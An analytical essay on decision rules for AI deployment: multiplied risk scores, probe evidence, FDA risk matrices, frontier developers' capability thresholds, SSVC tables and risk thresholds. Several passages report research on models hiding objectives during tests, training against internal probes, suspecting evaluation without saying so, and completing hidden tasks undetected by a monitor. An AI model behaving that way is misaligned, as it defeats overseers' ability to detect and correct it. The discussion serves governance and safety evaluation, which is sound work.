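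In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) examine 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments on AI and argue that governments increasingly want evidence that models have no hidden objectives. Behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks a hidden objective, because a model that hides one during tests produces the same test results as a model that never had one. Seth and Sankarapu therefore want developers to give independent evaluators access to probes, interventions and comparisons of the model before and after safety training. They cite a study in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at a 1% false alarm rate.

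The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Konrad and colleagues accept that examining a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives, and that internal evidence is necessary where nothing else is reliable. Seth and Sankarapu concede that interpretability isn't yet mature enough to close the gap on its own, and that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as limits on bias.

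They differ more on what to do while the internal evidence is weak. Konrad and colleagues would let a well-defined use go ahead if people could check the outputs, monitor the results and withdraw permission. This works well for an agent that handles refunds, because its mistakes show up in the accounts and the company can pay the money back, but less well if the first visible failure would be a disaster or if nobody is monitoring the results. Konrad and colleagues report that only 62 of 692 AI medical devices approved in the US had documents that included a prospective study of how the device performed after release. Seth and Sankarapu would test whether outsiders can reproduce the internal evidence. If outsiders can't, Seth and Sankarapu would have governments narrow the claims that developers are asked to prove.

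How much missing interpretability evidence matters depends on what the risk rating means. System S has a risk rating of 1 and no interpretability evidence. If the 1 means that S makes few mistakes on refund requests, thousands of test requests can support it, and the missing evidence hardly matters. If the 1 means that S has no hidden objective, the same tests support it much less. The multiplied score is the same in both cases, because the missing evidence multiplies it by 5 either way.

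### A clean result and an alarm

Evidence about a flaw changes the probability that the flaw is there, not how much harm it would do. Suppose that 10% of models like the one under review have a hidden flaw, and that a probe flags 80% of flawed models and 5% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have the flaw, and the probe flags 80 of these and misses 20. It also wrongly flags 45 of the 900 sound models and clears the other 855.

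A clean result puts the model among 875, of which 20 are flawed, so the chance of a flaw falls from 10% to 2.3%. An alarm puts it among 125, of which 80 are flawed, so the chance rises to 64%.

| Share of flaws the probe catches | Chance of a flaw before | After a clean result | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2.3% | 64% |
| 30% | 10% | 7.6% | 40% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

All three probes have a 5% false alarm rate and are on the first rung of the causal ladder. But a clean result from the first is reassuring, one from the second barely changes the estimated chance of a flaw, and one from the third doesn't change it at all, because that probe raises an alarm equally often whether or not there is a flaw. A grade for the kind of evidence would not record this difference. The chance of a flaw after an alarm also depends on how common flaws are. If only 1% of models were flawed,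 that chance would be 14% for the best probe instead of 64%.

Suppose the flaw would cost £10 million. The expected loss is £1 million before anyone uses the 80% probe, about £230,000 after a clean result and £6.4 million after an alarm. The probe doesn't change the cost of the flaw, but an alarm gives the developer a reason to hold back the model.

The shortfall rating records how much evidence there is, not what the evidence shows, so a clean result and an alarming one can receive the same rating. This can produce absurd decisions. Suppose system Q is graded 2 for risk, 3 for shortfall and 5 for consequence. Its score is 30, and the gate blocks it. Its engineers then carry out an excellent investigation and prove that Q has a serious flaw. The evidence is now about as complete as it could be, so the shortfall falls to 1. Even if the assessors raise the risk rating to 5, the score is only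 5 × 1 × 5, or 25, and the gate lets Q through although it has been shown to be dangerous.

An organisation could try to fix this by counting only favourable evidence, so that evidence of a flaw gives a shortfall of 5. But a 5 could then mean either that nobody has looked for a flaw or that somebody has looked and found evidence of one. In the example with the 80% probe, the chance of a flaw is 10% in the first case and 64% in the second.

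The same calculation applies to Seth and Sankarapu's objection to behavioural tests. If flawed models pass a test as often as sound ones, passing it leaves the chance of a flaw at 10%, however many times the developer repeats it. Passing lowers that chance only if flawed models fail it more often than sound ones. The objection is therefore strongest for models that hide their flaws perfectly, and tests remain useful for models that hide them less well.

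Probes have a similar problem, because researchers usually measure the share of flaws a probe catches by using flaws they already know about, often ones they planted. Nobody can be sure that the probe would catch the same share of flaws that arose by accident. Seth and Sankarapu also warn that developers could train a model to do well on a particular kind of internal check. If such training cut the share of flaws caught from 80% to 5%, a clean result would be almost no evidence that the model was free of flaws, but the probe's published catch rate would still be 80%.

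### Counting the same finding twice

Assessors who hear about a clean probe result will probably lower the risk rating, and they should, because the result makes it less likely that the model is flawed. They may also lower the rating for evidence shortfall, because there is now more evidence. Each change makes sense by itself, but multiplying the ratings counts the same result twice.

For example, suppose a system starts with a risk rating of 3, a shortfall of 4 and a consequence rating of 4.

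| How assessors use the clean result | Risk | Evidence shortfall | Consequence | Score | Gate at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They ignore it | 3 | 4 | 4 | 48 | Blocked |
| They lower the risk rating | 2 | 4 | 4 | 32 | Blocked |
| They lower the shortfall | 3 | 3 | 4 | 36 | Blocked |
| They lower both | 2 | 3 | 4 | 24 | Passes |

The system passes only if the same probe result is counted twice. If the ratings were probabilities, counting the result once would lower the chance of a flaw from 10% to 2.3%. Counting it again would wrongly lower the chance to 0.5%, as if a second, independent probe had also found no flaw.

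Assessors have good reason to give one rating for their best estimate of the risk and another for how firm that estimate is, and new evidence can properly change both. That doesn't justify multiplying them, because a firmer estimate isn't necessarily a lower one. If more evidence confirms that a risk rating of 3 is right, the rating should stay at 3, but the product falls as if the system had become safer.

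Different kinds of evidence can also overlap. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence for safety arguments into seven families, including empirical, mechanistic and expert-driven evidence, but doesn't treat them as mutually exclusive. That's fine for a written argument, where a reader can see that an expert's opinion rests on the same probe as the mechanistic evidence. If assessors gave each family a number and combined the numbers, the result wouldn't show that overlap.

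Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, argues that any probability depends on the knowledge behind it. To keep the two judgments apart, he proposes that assessors report the strength of that knowledge beside the risk rating. In a version he developed with Roger Flage, knowledge is strong if the assumptions are reasonable, there is plenty of reliable data, experts agree, and the processes are understood well enough to predict. It is weak if, for example, the data are poor or experts disagree, and cases in between get a middle grade.

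If S's tests were few or unlike its real use, S would then have a risk rating of 1 with weak knowledge, and a reader would see that the low rating might be wrong. The multiplied score of 25 doesn't show this, because it is close to P's 27. If engineers proved that Q had a serious flaw, its entry would change to a high risk with strong knowledge, so a reader would see that the finding was bad news.

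Strength of knowledge is still an ordinal grade that people can disagree about, and an organisation needs a separate rule for deciding what to do with a system like S. The grade also covers much more than interpretability. If S ran for years in the same kind of work, with careful records and hardly any failures, assessors could reasonably claim strong knowledge of its failure rate in that work, even if nobody had ever examined its internals.

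## How a drug regulator and AI developers reach decisions

The US drug regulator and the AI developer Anthropic both have to make serious decisions on incomplete evidence about models. Both grade risks, but neither multiplies the grades in its published rules. Each decides how much evidence or protection to require based on the risk, then judges whether there is enough.

### A drug trial and a batch of vials

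The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs companies may sell in the United States, and companies increasingly use AI to produce some of the evidence they send it. FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) describes seven steps for showing that people can trust an AI model for a particular use. In the third step, the company assesses model risk, which combines model influence (how much the model's output counts compared with the other evidence) and decision consequence (how serious the result of a wrong decision would be).

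One of the FDA's examples is a hypothetical Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants who can go home. The model alone would decide who goes home, so its influence is high. A participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction without proper treatment nearby, so the consequence is also high. The FDA therefore rates the model risk as high.

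In the other example, a model examines images of vials of Drug B to check that they contain the right amount. Wrong volumes could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high again. But the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch, which makes the model's influence low. The FDA rates the model risk as medium.

The FDA provides a matrix for combining the two grades, not a formula, and says that using it takes expertise and judgement. If low, medium and high were labelled 1, 2 and 3 and the grades were multiplied, Drug A would score 9 and Drug B 3, but somebody would still have to decide that a 3 means medium.

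A rule that used only the order of grades on a shared scale would have to rate Drug B's model either low or high. The FDA can choose medium because its matrix is a decision table with fixed grades. The agency has judged that a second check partly makes up for a serious consequence. This is reasonable because a model can do less damage if people don't rely on it alone.

The FDA also guards against counting the same fact twice. Companies must rate influence and consequence independently, and they must ignore how they plan to use the model when they rate the consequence. The batch samples for Drug B therefore lower the influence rating but don't change the consequence rating. The FDA recommends that companies consider both the severity of a bad outcome and its probability when they rate the consequence, so one rating has to cover both.

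### Evidence as a requirement

The FDA's approach differs most from the multiplied score in how it treats evidence. In the score, a low risk rating can offset missing evidence, which is how system S passes the gate. Under the FDA's approach, Drug A's high model risk would call for stricter performance criteria and more documentation. The FDA may ask for only minimal information about a low-risk model, but it may ask for everything on its list and more about a high-risk one.

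If the evidence falls short, the company should reduce the model's influence or adjust the model in response to the FDA's feedback, according to *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry* (2025), a summary of the seven steps by the law firm Faegre Drinker. For Drug A, the company might have a doctor assess each participant in addition to using the model. This would lower the model risk by changing what happens to the participants, whereas raising a grade for evidence changes only the score.

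The FDA recognises that it can be hard to understand how a model reaches its conclusions, and mainly addresses this by having companies describe the model's design, inputs, parameters and training data. A probe of the model's activations could count as supporting evidence, but the FDA doesn't require any particular interpretability method before it will trust a model.

The FDA's guidance isn't binding, and in July 2026 the US health department's database still listed it as a draft. It may still reflect existing practice. When the FDA announced the guidance, it said the approach was consistent with how its staff had been reviewing applications, and that it drew on more than 500 submissions with AI components since 2016. The announcement doesn't give the outcomes of those reviews, so we can't tell from it how well the approach works.

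### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

AI developers have a harder problem because they release general-purpose models and can't list every decision people will use them for. Anthropic therefore starts from what a model can do. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds for catastrophic risks, and a model that crosses one needs matching safeguards. Anthropic then judges how much risk remains.

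Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, applies four of these thresholds. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards in areas such as biology, and only approved users can access it.

| Threat | What crosses the threshold | Anthropic's judgement of Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Treated as crossed |
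| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Replacing scarce, world-leading experts | Not crossed |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Heavy reliance on the AI, access to sensitive assets, and the ability to act alone and hide it | Crossed, with low remaining risk |
| Automated AI research | Replacing all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speeding up progress | Not crossed |

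These rules join conditions with "and" and "or". The third threat applies only if every condition on its list is met, so it excludes an AI with no access to sensitive assets, however capable. The fourth applies if either of its two conditions is met, so it includes a model that speeds up research enough, even if the model couldn't replace anyone. Relabelling the grades can't change the result as long as each cut-off moves with its grade. The rules also don't require anyone to decide how much autonomy a given amount of access is worth.

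Crossing a threshold doesn't automatically stop a release. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help with known weapons, so it uses classifiers that check requests in real time, controls on who is exempt from them, and security against theft of the model. It judges the remaining risk "low, but still not negligible". A developer can also add safeguards when it judges that a model is close to a threshold but hasn't crossed it, as Anthropic did for novel weapons.

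The 2025 frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind both tied the safeguards a model needed to its capability level, and neither multiplied a capability grade by a safeguard grade. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised that April, required a model with "High" capability to have sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability to have them during development too. An internal group reviewed the safeguards and advised the company's leaders, who decided. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised that September, a model that reached a critical capability level needed mitigations and a written argument that they had made the risk acceptable.

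### How Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1

Anthropic uses ordinal ratings as evidence. Experts in biology and chemistry rated how much the model helped them, on a scale from 0 to 4, and how feasible the resulting attack scenarios were, on a scale from 0 to 3. Two chemistry experts gave the model's help a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but another gave it a 0. The biology experts' median was 2.

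Anthropic plots each expert's ratings instead of multiplying them. If it had multiplied them, the third chemist's product would have been 0 even for a fully feasible attack, while a colleague's could have been 9. With the plot, readers can see that the experts disagreed and ask why.

The automated tests had numerical benchmarks, but these didn't determine the decision either. On two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a test of whether it could design DNA that gets past screening, it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, well short of even the lower level of concern. Anthropic concluded that the model might have crossed the threshold for known weapons and treated it as if it had.

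For novel weapons, it relied more on descriptions of how the model failed. The experts found that Mythos 5.1 rarely had new ideas, gave figures that turned out to be guesses, and made mistakes that only specialists would catch. These failures are relevant to whether a model could replace a rare expert, and they would not have been visible in a single number.

### Where evidence about internals enters

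Internal evidence had a less direct role. Anthropic's "white-box" analyses, which examine the model's internals, mainly helped it decide how far to trust the behavioural tests. It placed them in the part of its alignment assessment that covers the assessment's own reliability.

Results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, show why this matters. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, describes how Anthropic broke the model's activations into features that people can name, such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Another tool turned activations into written descriptions. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the same summary, the model's output expressed suspicion of a test in 1.1% of the turns in a behavioural audit. In another 6.5%, its activations suggested suspicion that its output didn't express, and a further 9.4% were unclear.

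Someone who read only the outputs would have missed most of this. The figures are uncertain because the tool that writes the descriptions isn't directly rewarded in training for being faithful. But if a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. The multiplied score could still fall, as Q's did when its engineers proved that Q had a serious flaw.

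Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) then uses the alignment assessment in a longer argument, which draws on eight claims to judge the overall risk from misalignment. The third claim is that unnoticed, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". The alignment assessment is one of four lines of evidence for this claim. Taken separately, the four make such misalignment "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "unlikely".

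Four weaker conclusions can reasonably support a stronger one, but only if they are sufficiently independent. Suppose the chance of misalignment would be 50% without any of this evidence, and each line of evidence by itself would lower it to 20%. Four independent lines would lower it to 0.4%. If all four reflected the same underlying facts, the chance would stay at 20%. The wording of the conclusions doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, so readers have to examine the argument.

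This part of the argument is compensatory. Anthropic had used Mythos 5.1 internally for less time than its predecessor, so it considered the alignment assessment somewhat weaker evidence. It kept the same overall confidence because other lines of evidence supported the claim. Unlike with the multiplied score, Anthropic names the evidence that is supposed to make up for the weakness, so others can dispute it.

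Verbal grades can hide changes, as numerical ones can. In one test, Mythos 5.1 completed hidden tasks without detection up to 22% of the time, compared with 15% for Mythos Preview against an older monitor. Anthropic didn't think this significantly weakened its case, and the overall risk grade stayed at "low". Anthropic had raised the grade from "very low" in August because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, though it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower grade.

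### Disputes over where the line is

Anthropic released the next version on 9 November 2026. It was again one model with two sets of safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on its system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the model hadn't crossed the threshold for novel biological weapons, but wanted to know what result would have crossed it. He called such judgements "a function of vibes", though he thought they usually led to good decisions.

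The biology results he quotes show how much judgement is involved. In a 16-hour exercise, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the Mythos 5.2 submissions without the model, compared with 8.4 days for the Claude Opus 5.5 submissions. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A formula could combine these figures, but whoever set its weights would still have to judge whether saving time matters more than producing a workable plan.

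Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be below its threshold for automated AI research, partly because it saw no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. Mowshowitz disagreed. He cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3. If the two figures measure the same thing, 1.9 is just short of a doubling and 3 is well above it, so the decision depends on how sure Anthropic has to be before it treats a threshold as crossed.

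A test can also understate what a model can do. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of the Mythos 5.1 assessment, looks at a task that compared the model's results in designing RNA sequences with people's. The reviewers estimate that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. The difference wouldn't matter much if the model were far below the threshold, but it matters more as models get closer.

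Outsiders can check only some of this. Anthropic removed many of its measures of research acceleration from the public Risk Report because they are sensitive. METR, which tested Mythos 5.1 before release, used one source that it couldn't disclose, and said it wasn't verifying whether Anthropic complied with its own thresholds. The published argument may therefore leave out considerations that affected the release. Anthropic also sets the thresholds it must comply with, and it revised those for AI research and novel weapons between risk reports, though the revisions may be improvements.

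The fact that these organisations don't multiply ratings doesn't show that doing so is wrong. Car makers multiplied three ratings until 2019, and their widespread use of the method didn't make it sound. The case for thresholds has to rest on their results, but the lack of a catastrophe so far in the public record of releases could be due to either good rules or luck.

### Testing the people who decide

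A judgement in words is only as good as the person making it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that decision-makers may approve a polished safety argument without understanding it, especially if they are in a hurry and AI wrote some of the documents. They propose that decision-makers show that they understand four things:

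- the argument and evidence that the system is safe
- the system and the setting in which people will use it
- the decision, including what follows if it is wrong
- why this is the right decision to be considering, rather than some alternative.

The last of the four items works as a gate, so the first three can't make up for failing it. For example, an executive who understood everything about releasing a model to the public would still fail if they had never asked whether a limited release would be better.

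Each decision-maker would write a Personal Understanding Statement, supported by evidence that they can explain, reason about, challenge and revise the case, and predict how it would change. They might have to defend it without help from AI, or find the flaw in plausible AI-generated reasoning. They could rely on specialists for some parts, but would have to say which parts and why those specialists deserve trust.

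They would also list what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. For example, an executive might not know how a tool translates activations into text. If the decision depends only on the tool's measured reliability, she can record the gap and proceed. If it depends on whether the safety tests resemble customers' use, and she doesn't know whether they do, she has to find out, justify relying on someone who knows, or decline to decide. Using a composite score requires none of this, since someone can compare 25 with 30 without knowing what either number means.

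Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. They considered the risk that the agent might secretly pursue its own aims, starting from a safety argument that Google DeepMind had published. Trying to justify their understanding led them to change the safety argument, the system and even the decision. They also applied the method to the argument that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, where there is much less direct evidence to check.

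The proposal could become another form to fill in, particularly in the rushed organisations that need it most. Barrett and colleagues devised tests of understanding for all four items, but nobody has taken them yet, so there is no evidence that people who pass would make better decisions.

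## Other decision rules, applied to the same three systems

An organisation that stops multiplying its ratings can decide what to do with P, Q and S by using rules that depend only on the order of the grades, or it can replace the grades with probabilities and amounts of money. The table applies examples of both approaches to the three systems and lists each system's grades in the order risk, evidence shortfall, consequence.

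| Rule | What it needs | P (3, 3, 3) | Q (2, 3, 5) | S (1, 5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block products of 30 or more | Three ratings | Permit | Block | Permit |
| Block any 5 | Three ratings | Permit | Block | Block |
| Risk and shortfall no higher than 3 | Two ratings | Permit | Permit | Block |
| Decision table | Three ratings, and a decision for every combination | Permit with monitoring | Review | Block |
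| Expected loss below £50 | The chance and size of the loss | Permit | Block | Permit at a 0.01% chance of failure, block at 1% |
| A limit for each size of loss | The chance of losing at least each amount | Permit | Block | Permit at 0.01%, block at 1% |
| Hard limits, with a score beneath them | Three ratings, and limits for the worst cases | Permit | Review | Block |

Every rule permits P. They disagree only about Q and S, the two systems with the worst consequence rating.

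### Blocking any 5

The simplest alternative blocks every system with a 5 on any scale, so it blocks Q and S. Like the veto described earlier, it doesn't need a common scale, but each 5 must be bad enough to justify blocking a system on its own.

The worst-rating rule blocks 61 of the 125 combinations of ratings, and the product gate blocks 44. Only 34 are blocked by both. Several fairly bad ratings together don't trigger the worst-rating rule, so it permits a system rated 4 on all three scales, which the product gate blocks because its score is 64.

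Vetoes based on consequence can block too much. A developer can make a model fail less often or collect more evidence about it, but software that controls a hospital ventilator will always be able to kill someone. If its consequence is rated 5, the rule permanently bars all such software, even when it is safer than what the hospital uses now.

The organisation could instead limit only the ratings that developers can improve. If it accepts nothing above a 3 for risk or for evidence shortfall, it can deploy Q but not S, and S's developer knows to collect more evidence. But this rule ignores consequence, so it permits a system rated 3, 3, 5 as well as one rated 3, 3, 1. Most people would want stricter limits when the consequences are worse, as the FDA does for drug companies' models.

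### Six requirements for each use

Konrad and colleagues, who argue that evidence about internals shouldn't be the deciding test, propose a set of minimum requirements called Verification Coverage. It doesn't use ratings. For each use of an AI system, an assessor answers six yes-or-no questions:

- Does real use stay within the task that the permission covers?
- Can somebody check the outputs?
- Would monitoring detect failures after release?
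- Is a named person or organisation responsible?
- Can affected people get reasons and appeal?
- Are there agreed triggers and procedures for withdrawing the system?

A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, and the result is the lowest of the six, so a system with a single 0 is not permitted. If all six are 1, the institution may consider the system but still has to judge the remaining risk. Konrad and colleagues accept a weighted average as a convenience, as long as it never replaces the full list. With equal weights, a system that lacks only monitoring and one that lacks only appeals would both average 0.83, although they need different repairs.

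The ratings alone don't determine whether P, Q and S pass. P would fail if it judged benefit claims and the applicants it rejected couldn't appeal. S could pass without interpretability evidence if it drafted invoices that an accountant checked, but not if it gave advice that nobody could check.

These requirements are strict. Konrad and colleagues grade the existing rules for medicine, credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice as high, medium or low on each requirement, and all five fields have at least one low. If a low counted as a 0, existing rules alone would not be enough for permission in any of them. The monitoring requirement would also stop most of the AI medical devices already approved in the US, because few have a documented study of their performance after release.

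Konrad and colleagues mostly accept this. They say that a system whose outputs nobody can check can still support a human decision but shouldn't act alone, and that the weakest requirement shows what to repair next. That's a good answer when the repair is quick. When it would take years, people lose the system's benefits in the meantime, and the rule doesn't include that loss.

A yes-or-no answer also hides differences of degree. The suggested measure for the first question is the share of real queries that fall within the permitted task, so someone has to decide whether 90% counts as a yes.

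### SSVC, step by step

A decision table can have more outcomes than yes and no. Security teams use one called the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) to decide how urgently to fix a software flaw. In the version published by CISA (2022), the US cybersecurity agency, an analyst answers four questions.

1. Are attackers using the flaw? The answer is "none" if there is no sign of attacks and no public method, "public PoC" (proof of concept) if somebody has published a method, and "active" if attackers are using it.
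2. Can attackers reliably automate the attack, from finding targets to breaking in? The answer is yes or no.
3. How much control would they get? The answer is partial or total.
4. How much would it matter to essential work and to people's well-being? The answer is low, medium or high.

The fourth answer comes from a separate small table that uses a worst-rating rule. The analyst grades how heavily essential work depends on the software and how badly a compromise could hurt people, and the worse grade becomes the answer.

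The answers can combine in 36 ways, and each combination leads to one of four outcomes. "Track" means fixing the flaw in the normal round of updates, and "Track*" means doing the same but monitoring the flaw more closely. "Attend" means fixing it sooner and involving supervisors. "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible and involving the organisation's leaders.

Suppose a hospital can't work without its scheduling software, which has a flaw that gives attackers total control. They can't automate the attack.

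| Use by attackers | Outcome |
|---|---|
| None | Track* |
| Public PoC | Attend |
| Active | Act |

The analyst never has to decide how many times worse "active" is than "none".

No product of grades could reproduce CISA's table. Suppose attackers can automate flaw A but gain only partial control from it, while flaw B gives them total control but can't be automated. If there are no known attacks and the effect on work and well-being is high, A gets Attend and B only Track*. If there is a published method and the effect is medium, A gets Track and B gets Track*, which reverses their order. A product can't reverse the order, whatever positive numbers the answers have, because the flaws share the same answers on known attacks and effect in each situation, and those cancel out.

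The reversal may be deliberate or an oversight. Either way, a reader can find the four rows and ask about them.

### Whose values are in the table

CERT/CC's *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance*, which explains how to adapt SSVC, suggests that decision tables make value judgements visible, because a team's appetite for risk appears directly in the outcome it gives each row. That would answer another objection to the tables, that they hide value judgements because someone has simply written down the answers. Two teams can use the same questions, fill in different outcomes, and see exactly where they disagree. The guide recommends discussing rows by number, so that people can easily raise a doubt by saying "I'm unsure about row 16".

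A formula puts the same judgements in the labels and the threshold, where they are harder to see. An organisation that switched to the earlier gate with doubling labels would refuse nine more combinations without having considered any of them. But a table shows only what people decided, so they also need to write down their reasons, at least for the rows they argued about.

A decision table with three scales of five grades has 125 rows, and people are unlikely to argue carefully about that many. CERT/CC suggests that a table may be too big if it averages more than 15 rows per outcome. With three outcomes, this one would average about 42. Using three grades on each scale would reduce the table to 27 rows, or an average of nine per outcome.

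Suppose an organisation does this by merging grades 1 and 2 into "low" and grades 4 and 5 into "high". P is in the middle on every scale, so the organisation might permit it with monitoring. Q has a low risk, a middling shortfall and a high consequence, so it might go to a reviewer. S has a low risk but a high shortfall and a high consequence. The organisation might block it until it has more evidence, because a failure would be severe and there is little reason to trust the low risk rating. Another organisation could reasonably fill in these rows differently.

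A table still depends on the answers people put into it. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) warns that SSVC's qualitative questions may produce subjective and inconsistent answers. CISA leaves out "unknown" as an answer, so its analysts choose the most reasonable assumption from past events, which CISA says requires reliable historical evidence. New AI models have little history, so a table for them should include "unknown", and a rating of high evidence shortfall could represent it.

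Answers can also go out of date. In the 72-row example in CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment*, a flaw under attack on a system open to the internet can require immediate action. An effective firewall rule can lower the priority by making the system less exposed, but only until someone changes the rule. Permission given to an AI system because of a safeguard should likewise end when the safeguard is no longer in place.

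### Expected losses of 10, 100 and 10

None of these rules determines whether Q's rarer but more serious failures outweigh P's. To work that out, the organisation needs to assign amounts to the grades. The earlier tenfold scale does this, with risk grades running from 0.01% to 100% and consequence grades from £10 to £100,000.

| System | Chance of failure | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
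| P | 1% | £1,000 | £10 |
| Q | 0.1% | £100,000 | £100 |
| S | 0.01% | £100,000 | £10 |

A gate set at an expected loss of £50 permits P and S and blocks Q. The calculation doesn't account for S's missing evidence, which affects how far anyone should trust the 0.01% estimate of its chance of failure. If that chance could be as high as 1%, S's expected loss could reach £1,000, far above those of P and Q.

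The organisation can weight the two estimates by how likely it thinks each is, instead of assuming the worst. If it gives 0.01% a 95% chance of being right and 1% a 5% chance, S's expected loss is 0.95 × £10 + 0.05 × £1,000, or £59.50, and the gate blocks S. If it gives 1% only a 4% chance, the expected loss is £49.60 and S passes. The decision therefore changes when that chance is about 4%.

Test results can narrow this down. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives a formula for a system that passes n independent tests without a failure. With 95% confidence, its chance of failure is no higher than

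1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 299 clean tests, this limit is 1%. The developer would need 29,956 clean tests to lower it to 0.01%. So if assessors gave S a 1 for risk because it had passed 299 tests, they couldn't rule out a failure rate close to 1%. The limit also applies only if the tests resemble real use and are independent, and several questions about the same document may not be independent.

An expected-loss gate fails if people trust a bad estimate. It also ignores benefits unless someone adds them. If Q would earn its owner £10,000, refusing to deploy it over an expected loss of £100 would be odd.

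### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

Regulators in other industries often set a limit on the risk itself. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For a British nuclear plant, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many industries use a pair of limits like this. Between the two limits, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

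Suppose an organisation calls expected losses above £500 unacceptable and those below £20 acceptable. P is acceptable. Q, at £100, is in between, so its developer must look for affordable ways to make it safer. S could be anywhere from £10 to £1,000, which means it could be acceptable, unacceptable or in between, so the first step is to find out more about it.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) take these examples from other industries and ask whether developers of the most advanced models should set such limits. Developers mostly use capability thresholds, as Anthropic does, whereas a risk threshold limits how likely and severe the harm may be. A risk threshold can use one unit for very different dangers, and a company that sets it in advance will find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

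But the company then has a reason to produce low estimates instead. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate steps, such as acquiring a biological weapon and releasing it, so that no assessor estimates the whole risk. They also concede that people may never agree on the right limit. In a survey they cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries.

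"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" concludes that risk estimates for AI should inform decisions but are too unreliable to determine them. It recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

Capability thresholds also have weaknesses. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that phrases such as "meaningful uplift", used for help with biological weapons, are too imprecise to enforce consistently. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) write in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces a risk without measuring that risk.

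Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to connect the two in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. For each kind of cyberattack, they multiply the number of attempts a year, the chance of success and the harm per success. These are real quantities, so the product is an expected harm. They then compare the harm AI adds with $1 billion, the damage threshold in California law's definition of catastrophic risk.

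Under Anterola and colleagues' central assumptions, a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would stay below $1 billion only if restrictions cut exposure to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access. The 1.5% figure rests partly on an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year. The low end of that estimate's range, $100 billion, would raise the figure to 7.5%, and the high end, $1 trillion, would lower it to 0.75%. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the other inputs themselves and call the results illustrative.

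A model reaches their lowest proposed threshold by completing a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, regardless of the calculation. GPT-5.5 did this in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten, while none of the earlier models they list did it. They require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero to avoid relying on a single noisy result, but with the kind of interval they chose, one success is always enough. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number.

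### Warnings that rise with the danger

A single expected loss doesn't show whether the danger comes from frequent small harms or rare large ones. Weather forecasters have a way to keep these apart. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) starts from a flaw in some severe-weather matrices. Suppose a warning requires at least a 10% chance in one of the categories.

| Forecast | Moderate rain | Severe rain | Extreme rain | Warning |
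|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 9% | 9% | None |
| B | 11% | 0% | 0% | Yellow |

A is clearly more threatening, with a 27% chance of at least moderate rain, but only B produces a warning.

Taggart and Wilke fix this by nesting the categories. In their example for Sydney, the forecaster gives the chances of more than 100 mm, 150 mm and 200 mm of rain in a day. Forecast A becomes 27%, 18% and 9%. Each probability leads to a warning level in its own column, and the warning is the highest of these levels. Under this rule, the warning can't go down when heavy rain becomes more likely or more severe. They also provide a way to score forecasts against what happened, and forecasters can expect their best score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

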